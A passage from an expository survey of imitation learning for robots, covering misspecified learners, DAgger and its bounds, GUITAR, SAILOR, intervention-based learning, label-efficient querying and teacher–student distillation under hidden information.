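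This method needs no density ratios, and it changes which states the learner visits, while ALICE treats those states as fixed in each round. But the learner has to practice, and in the worst case reinforcement learning has to try every path through a task to find the one that earns a reward. A common shortcut is to start practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so that the learner begins close to success. Earlier proofs that this works assumed a realizable expert.

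### When the learner cannot follow the expert's path

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot reach that point, so practicing from there is wasted.

A result from Jia and colleagues shows that a simulator alone does not make a misspecified task tractable. For tasks with T two-way decisions, there are problems with up to 2ᵀ candidate policies in which any algorithm that gets close to the best result needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies. At T = 30, that can mean about a billion queries. This holds whether the queries go to a simulator or to an expert who reveals the exact value of any action. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that needs few demonstrations, so a shortage of them is not the cause. But their method compares every pair of policies,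 which is as impractical for neural networks as the estimator that Rohatgi and colleagues studied. The negative result is compatible with the 2021 bounds because it does not assume a finite C.

Their positive result therefore needs a condition on the policy class, which they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. Take any policy the learner might currently have and any reward it might be training on. In each expert state, some action improves most on the current policy. The completeness error ε_Π compares the average improvement from taking that best action everywhere with the largest average improvement that any single policy in the class can deliver, in the worst case over current policies and rewards. A class can have a small ε_Π without containing the expert's policy, as long as it offers alternatives that are nearly as good. With unlimited expert data, the learner then falls short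 of the expert by at most

Tε_Π + T²ε_opt + T√(ln|R|/n)

where ε_opt is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |R| is the number of reward functions and n is the number of rounds. More practice and more rounds shrink everything except Tε_Π. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that their algorithm avoids quadratic compounding when ε_Π is bounded by a constant. But rewards are at most 1 per step, so no learner can fall short by more than T, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1. They also acknowledge that the condition ignores whether any policy can recover from a mistake, for example at the edge of a cliff.

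The analysis also indicates that the starting points for practice should cover the states of the best policy the learner can carry out, because the learner ends up competing with the policies whose states they cover. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, but imperfect runs by a robot with the same body may cover its states better than an expert's runs do. Coverage still matters here, but the relevant question is how well the practice data cover the best feasible policy's states, rather than how well the expert covers the learner's states.

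To test this, they compared three versions of inverse reinforcement learning that differ only in where the learner starts: the normal start of the task, the expert's states, or states that the learner can reach. They call the last version GUITAR. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find another route through a maze because a block closed the expert's corridor, and only GUITAR succeeded. In another, a limit of 50 steps kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than the version that started from expert states. They also changed the joint ranges and limb sizes of two simulated robots so that the learner could not physically reach the expert's states. GUITAR learned faster than the version with the normal start, and cloning did poorly throughout.

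These tests favored GUITAR. Its starting states came from a policy that reinforcement learning had already trained for the learner's own maze or body, and the researchers did not test cloning that policy's data alone. In the blocked maze, they also gave the reward function only the robot's position along one axis, which hides the difference between the two routes. An appendix uses less convenient data, made by adding random actions to the expert's runs. With that data, GUITAR's benefit depended on how well the data covered the expert's states, and there was no benefit on the Humanoid task.

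The blocked maze is also a problem for the 2021 scheme. The expert never took the learner's route, so C is infinite and the task counts as Hard, the regime in which Spencer and colleagues consider an interactive expert necessary. GUITAR worked without one because it had other data about the route and a reward that did not depend on copying the expert's actions.

### Learning to search for a way back

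SAILOR (Searching Across Imagined Latents Online for Recovery) learns its own simulator. Jain, Mohta and colleagues introduced it in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) for robot arms that work from camera images. Gokul Swamy conceived the project, and Choudhury advised on it.

SAILOR starts with a diffusion policy, a common type of cloned robot policy that produces a short plan by gradually removing noise from a random one. It adds a world model, which predicts what a plan would lead to, and a reward model, trained as in inverse reinforcement learning, which scores how closely the predicted states resemble the expert's. Another network estimates the value of what comes after the plan's eight steps. Before each action, a planner tries 256 random corrections to the cloned plan inside the world model, concentrates on the best ones, and repeats this six times. The robot carries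 out only the first action of the corrected plan, then plans again.

During the first fifth of its practice, the robot runs the cloned policy alone, so that the models train on its typical mistakes. After that it practises with the planner, and the world model trains on an equal mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own runs. Every ten rounds, the cloned policy also trains on the planner's corrections in states the robot has reached. This is like DAgger with the planner in place of the human. Performance dropped when Jain and colleagues left out the initial phase, the mixed data or the training on corrections.

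They tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks from three benchmarks, with 50 test runs for each of three random seeds. On every task and at every dataset size, it beat a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. On three tasks they gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations, as many as ten times the number SAILOR had, but the policy stopped improving after about 100 and still did worse than SAILOR. A version of inverse reinforcement learning without a world model also did worse, even with five times as much practice.

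A planner that searches against a learned reward may find plans that score well and still fail. Jain and colleagues tested for this by giving the planner eight times as many samples as in training, and performance did not drop.

SAILOR needs fewer demonstrations because it also practices, which the diffusion policy did not do. It was given 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice per task. In the task of moving a can to a bin, where a run lasts at most 200 steps, 500,000 steps is at least 2,500 runs. That many runs are easy to do in simulation but hard on a physical robot. The results are good evidence that practice can replace further demonstrations, but weaker evidence about the Goldilocks regime, because Jain and colleagues did not measure C or establish that the learner was misspecified. The diffusion policy stopped improving with more data, as a misspecified learner would, but a learner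 whose demonstrations rarely show a recovery might do the same.

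## The Hard regime: when the expert must be asked again

In the Hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visited. C is infinite, and reweighting the recordings no longer helps, because it only changes how much each recorded state counts and cannot add examples from the missing states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that interactive methods, in which the expert answers questions during training, are "inevitably required" for high performance in this regime. They also suspect that real tasks seldom need this when data are plentiful.

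### How DAgger works

The standard interactive method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
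5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

By the performance difference lemma, a policy that errs at rate ε on its own states has an extra cost of at most uTε. What remains is to show that DAgger finds such a policy. Let errᵢ(π) be the error rate of policy π on the states that the learner visited in round i, when it was running policy πᵢ. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves over all N rounds. The policies DAgger actually ran had a somewhat higher average error, because each one met its states before training on them. Call the difference γ_N. The best of the N policies cannot be worse than their average, so

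min errᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σ errᵢ(πᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N

and the lemma gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N)

Each retraining uses all the data so far, so each new round changes the policy less than the last. For suitable convex losses, γ_N shrinks roughly like 1/N, which leaves uTε.

This ε is the error on the learner's states, pooled over all rounds. For a misspecified learner, it can be much larger than cloning's error on the expert's states, because the pool includes difficult states the expert never visits. DAgger removes the extra factor of T, but it doesn't expand a narrow policy class.

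### What recoverability adds

The bound also depends on u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost. In an appendix, Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with three small decision problems. In each, state s₁ has a cost of 0 and every other state has a cost of 1 per step. The expert takes action a₁ in s₁ and stays there. It would take a₂ in any other state, but it never reaches one, so the recordings contain only a₁. A clone that leaves s₁ by mistake may keep choosing a₁ for the rest of the run.

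The problems differ in how long it takes to get back to s₁:

| Time needed to recover | Cloning | FAIL | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | T²ε | Tε | Tε |
| k steps | T²ε | T²ε | kTε |
| Recovery is impossible | T²ε | T²ε | T²ε |

FAIL, which matches the expert's next states in a simulator, handles the one-step problem because a₂ takes the learner directly to where the expert would be. If getting back takes k steps, no single action does this, and matching next states may not teach the learner to start back. In DAgger, the expert provides the right action at each step. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and k = 5, DAgger's bound is 0.5, while the bound for the other methods is 10.

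When recovery is impossible, the expert's advice comes too late to help.

The one-step problem also shows that an interactive expert is not always required. The expert never leaves s₁, so C is infinite, but FAIL still avoids compounding errors using only recordings and a simulator.

### Can a simulator replace the expert?

A paper from the same year, with two of the same authors, gives a more general reason to doubt the claim. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat imitation as a game between the learner and a discriminator that, like FAIL's, looks for functions on which the learner and the expert differ. They sort imitation methods by what the learner has access to during training, and prove a bound for each group:

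| What the learner can use | Examples | Extra cost, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Behavior cloning | εT² |
| Recordings and the environment | GAIL, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | εT |
| The environment and an expert who answers queries | DAgger | εHT |

H plays the same role as u. Judging by this table, practicing in the environment looks at least as good as querying an interactive expert, and better when mistakes are hard to repair.

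But ε is again a different quantity in each row. Take the earlier example of a learner that errs one time in ten at its first decision and never again, and suppose the error sends it over a cliff. With a discriminator that uses only the expert's states, the error counts as one bad decision in a run of 100, so ε is about 0.001 and εT² is 10. With a discriminator that uses the learner's own runs, the 99 steps at the bottom of the cliff also count, so ε is about 0.1 and εT is also 10. The learner is no better in the second case, but the simulator exposes the full consequences of the mistake during training, so the learner can look for a policy that avoids it.

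That search can be very hard. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree-shaped task in which every action leads to a new state. With three actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible runs, and a learner matching rewards may have to search them all. A learner that can ask an expert faces 20 separate choices among three actions, or 60 options in total.

The two positions conflict as worded, but each holds under certain conditions. A simulator can replace the expert if the true reward is among the functions the discriminator may choose, the learner can represent a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, and the search is manageable. (The theorems in *Of Moments and Matching* make the stronger assumption that the learner can represent the expert itself, so they do not strictly cover the Hard regime.) A misspecified learner does need the expert if there is no simulator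 or the search is too large, so "inevitably" is too strong.

Choudhury and Bagnell seem to have come to share this view. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy et al., 2022), which both co-wrote, summarizes the three regimes and states that the harder ones call for an interactive expert *or* an interactive simulator. Bagnell later went further and described interaction with the environment as more powerful than DAgger.

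An interactive expert is not always enough. In a toy experiment in *Of Moments and Matching*, the expert steers a drone around trees, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner that fits the average of these actions flies straight into a tree, and DAgger's extra labels do not help because the learner averages them too. Swamy and colleagues solved the problem by changing the loss so that a swerve in either direction counted as correct.

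### Learning from interventions

DAgger is also hard on the expert, who must label every state the learner visits, including many that a competent driver would never enter. If the expert labels states while the learner drives, the expert's steering has no effect on the car, and people who cannot feel the result of their corrections tend to respond late and then overcorrect.

In *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) let the expert behave more like a driving instructor. The learner drives while the expert watches, takes over when things go wrong, steers back to safety and returns control. EIL learns from the whole run, including the parts where the expert did not intervene. They presented a first version at a robotics conference in 2020 as *Learning from Interventions*.

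The learner gives each action in each state a score, where lower is better, and always takes the action with the lowest score. Every run then adds three kinds of constraint:

- While the expert leaves the learner alone, its actions are good enough, so their scores should be below a fixed threshold.
- The learner's last actions before a takeover are bad, so their scores should be above the threshold.
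- During the takeover, the expert's action should score lower than every alternative in that state.

Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. As in DAgger, data from all rounds accumulate, and the same argument bounds the loss on the learner's own runs. This guarantees only that the learner will avoid interventions about as well as the best policy in its class, not that it will perform as well as the expert.

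An earlier method, HG-DAgger, learns only from the expert's actions during takeovers. Spencer and colleagues show with a small example how this can fail. A learner may steer into trouble on every run but copy the expert's recovery perfectly. Its training loss is then zero, even though the expert has to keep intervening.

They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short maneuvers. The hardest task was a sharp right turn, with runs of up to 70 steps and 24 rounds of training. The first two columns show how many samples the car needed to avoid collisions reliably, and the last shows how jerkily the final policy steered.

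| Method | Samples from the expert | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Cloning never learned to avoid collisions. EIL learned to do so with about a minute of human driving. HG-DAgger needed even less, and half as many samples overall, but it had trained only on emergency corrections and weaved down the track. EIL drove the real car more smoothly, having also learned from the stretches where the expert did not intervene. In simulation, where another program acted as the expert, EIL did better than HG-DAgger, DAgger and cloning with the same number of expert samples.

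The simulations also showed that learning depends on how the expert intervenes. An expert who intervened too readily kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, and one who hardly ever intervened taught it very little. In a racing game, the simulated expert judged similar-looking situations very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Human supervisors may well be similarly inconsistent. One response is to explicitly model when a person intervenes, as Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) do in *MILE*. They report learning policies from just a handful of interventions.

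### Paying by the label

Foster and colleagues found that querying the expert cannot beat cloning in general, counting the whole runs that the expert labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead and reach a different conclusion.

Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert about that state alone and updates the policy at once. For a deterministic, realizable expert, N labels give an extra cost of at most

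uT(log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number of recorded state–action pairs makes up only N/T demonstrations, for which cloning's guarantee is of order RT log|Π|/N, where R is the largest possible cost of a run. Stagger's bound is therefore smaller by a factor of about R/u. If R = 100 and u = 5, it is worth asking the expert as long as an answer costs well under 20 times as much as a recorded step. Labeling a whole run at once wastes this advantage, because the learner cannot adjust between one label and the next.

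On four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps, Stagger often needed far fewer labels than cloning, and on several it matched or beat cloning with half as many. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. However, the experts in these tests were neural networks, so labeling took no human effort. Spencer and colleagues point out that people find it harder to answer isolated requests than to drive for a continuous stretch, and Li and Zhang acknowledge that giving a short corrective segment may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately.

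Li and Zhang also combine recordings with queries. In one example, the expert walks along a cliff edge and occasionally steps down to a safe slope. A wrong step at the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area, where the learner stays for the rest of the run unless it knows the way out. The expert never enters the rest area, so cloning does poorly even after it has seen about 80% of the slope. Stagger starts with no demonstrations and keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much. Their hybrid method learns to walk the edge from recordings, reaches the rest area and asks the expert what to do there, where a single label can help more than many further demonstrations.

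Stagger's theory assumes a realizable expert, so it doesn't directly apply to the Hard regime. But the example has the regime's other feature, a state that only the learner reaches, which suggests that missing coverage alone can make it worthwhile to query the expert.

### Experts who see what the learner cannot

A common cause of misspecification is that the expert has more information than the learner. Engineers often create this situation deliberately by training a teacher in simulation with access to the exact state of the world, then training a student to imitate it using only cameras.

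Sometimes the learner can work out the missing information as it goes. Swamy and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which a hidden fact, the context, stays fixed throughout a run. Their simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees only its own past pulls and the sometimes incorrect feedback on each.

Suppose the expert errs 10% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever A at random and gets negative feedback. A learner trained only on recordings treats the pull as though the expert had made it. Because the expert is usually right, the learner's belief that A is correct rises from 20% to about 79% despite the negative feedback. It will probably latch onto A again, since each further pull strengthens the belief whatever the feedback. A learner trained on its own runs treats its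 own pull as a guess and uses only the feedback, so its belief in A falls to about 10%.

In simulations of 2,000 pulls, the learner that discounted its own actions matched the expert at every setting except the one where the feedback was uninformative. The other learner succeeded at some settings and failed at nearby ones. Where it failed, it chose a lever at random, stuck with it and was right one time in five. It did better when the expert made more mistakes, because a less reliable expert covers more of what the learner will do.

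Swamy and colleagues prove a general version under two main conditions. Early mistakes must be recoverable, and the context must be identifiable, meaning that a long enough history reveals what the learner needs to know about it. If the policy class can also use that history, a learner trained on its own runs eventually does as well per step as the expert. This holds for DAgger and for methods that use a simulator in place of the expert. Cloning has no such guarantee, because its bound adds up every error from the start of the run.

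They also hid the target speed from two simulated robots. The clone performed worse when given its last five steps of history, while DAgger's performance did not drop sharply and its predictions of the expert's actions eventually improved. Each average comes from only four training runs.

DAgger can still fail when the teacher has information the student lacks. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), from Choudhury's group at Cornell, describes a robot looking for a coin in one of three closed boxes. The teacher is given the coin's location and heads straight for it. The student sees the same room every time, but the teacher's labels point left in one run, right in another and ahead in a third. A student that fits all of them wavers and reaches no box. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the same limit,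 that the student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions.

This doesn't contradict the lever example, where each action is a complete trial and a random choice uses up one pull. Reaching a box, by contrast, takes many consistent steps. A learner that ignores its own past actions avoids latching, but nothing keeps it moving toward the box it first chose.

Kim and colleagues therefore query the teacher less often. Their method, CritiQ, starts from a student that has learned by cloning to walk to one of the boxes. It requests a label only when a second network estimates that the student has reached a state the teacher's demonstrations do not cover, such as standing at the wrong box. With these labels, the student can learn to search the boxes in order. Kim and colleagues report better results than standard teacher–student methods in simulation and on real robots.

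However, their analysis of DAgger overstates the harm from conflicting labels. They argue that these labels raise the student's unavoidable error in every round, by an amount that works out to about 1/t in round t. Those increases would add up without limit, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. With three equally likely boxes, the student's disagreement with the teacher at the starting point settles at about two thirds. That is high enough to explain the dithering, but it does not keep rising as labels are added.

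Other recent work changes what the student or the teacher knows. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot that retrieves objects from a pile gets a memory of its past observations and a plan computed from the initial scene, so fewer situations look alike to it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which Bagnell co-wrote, compares imitating a better-informed expert with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks. The better method depends on how random the hidden dynamics are. A teacher trained for the exact conditions the student would face was not always the best one, and adding noise to the teacher's movements during its own training sometimes produced a better student.
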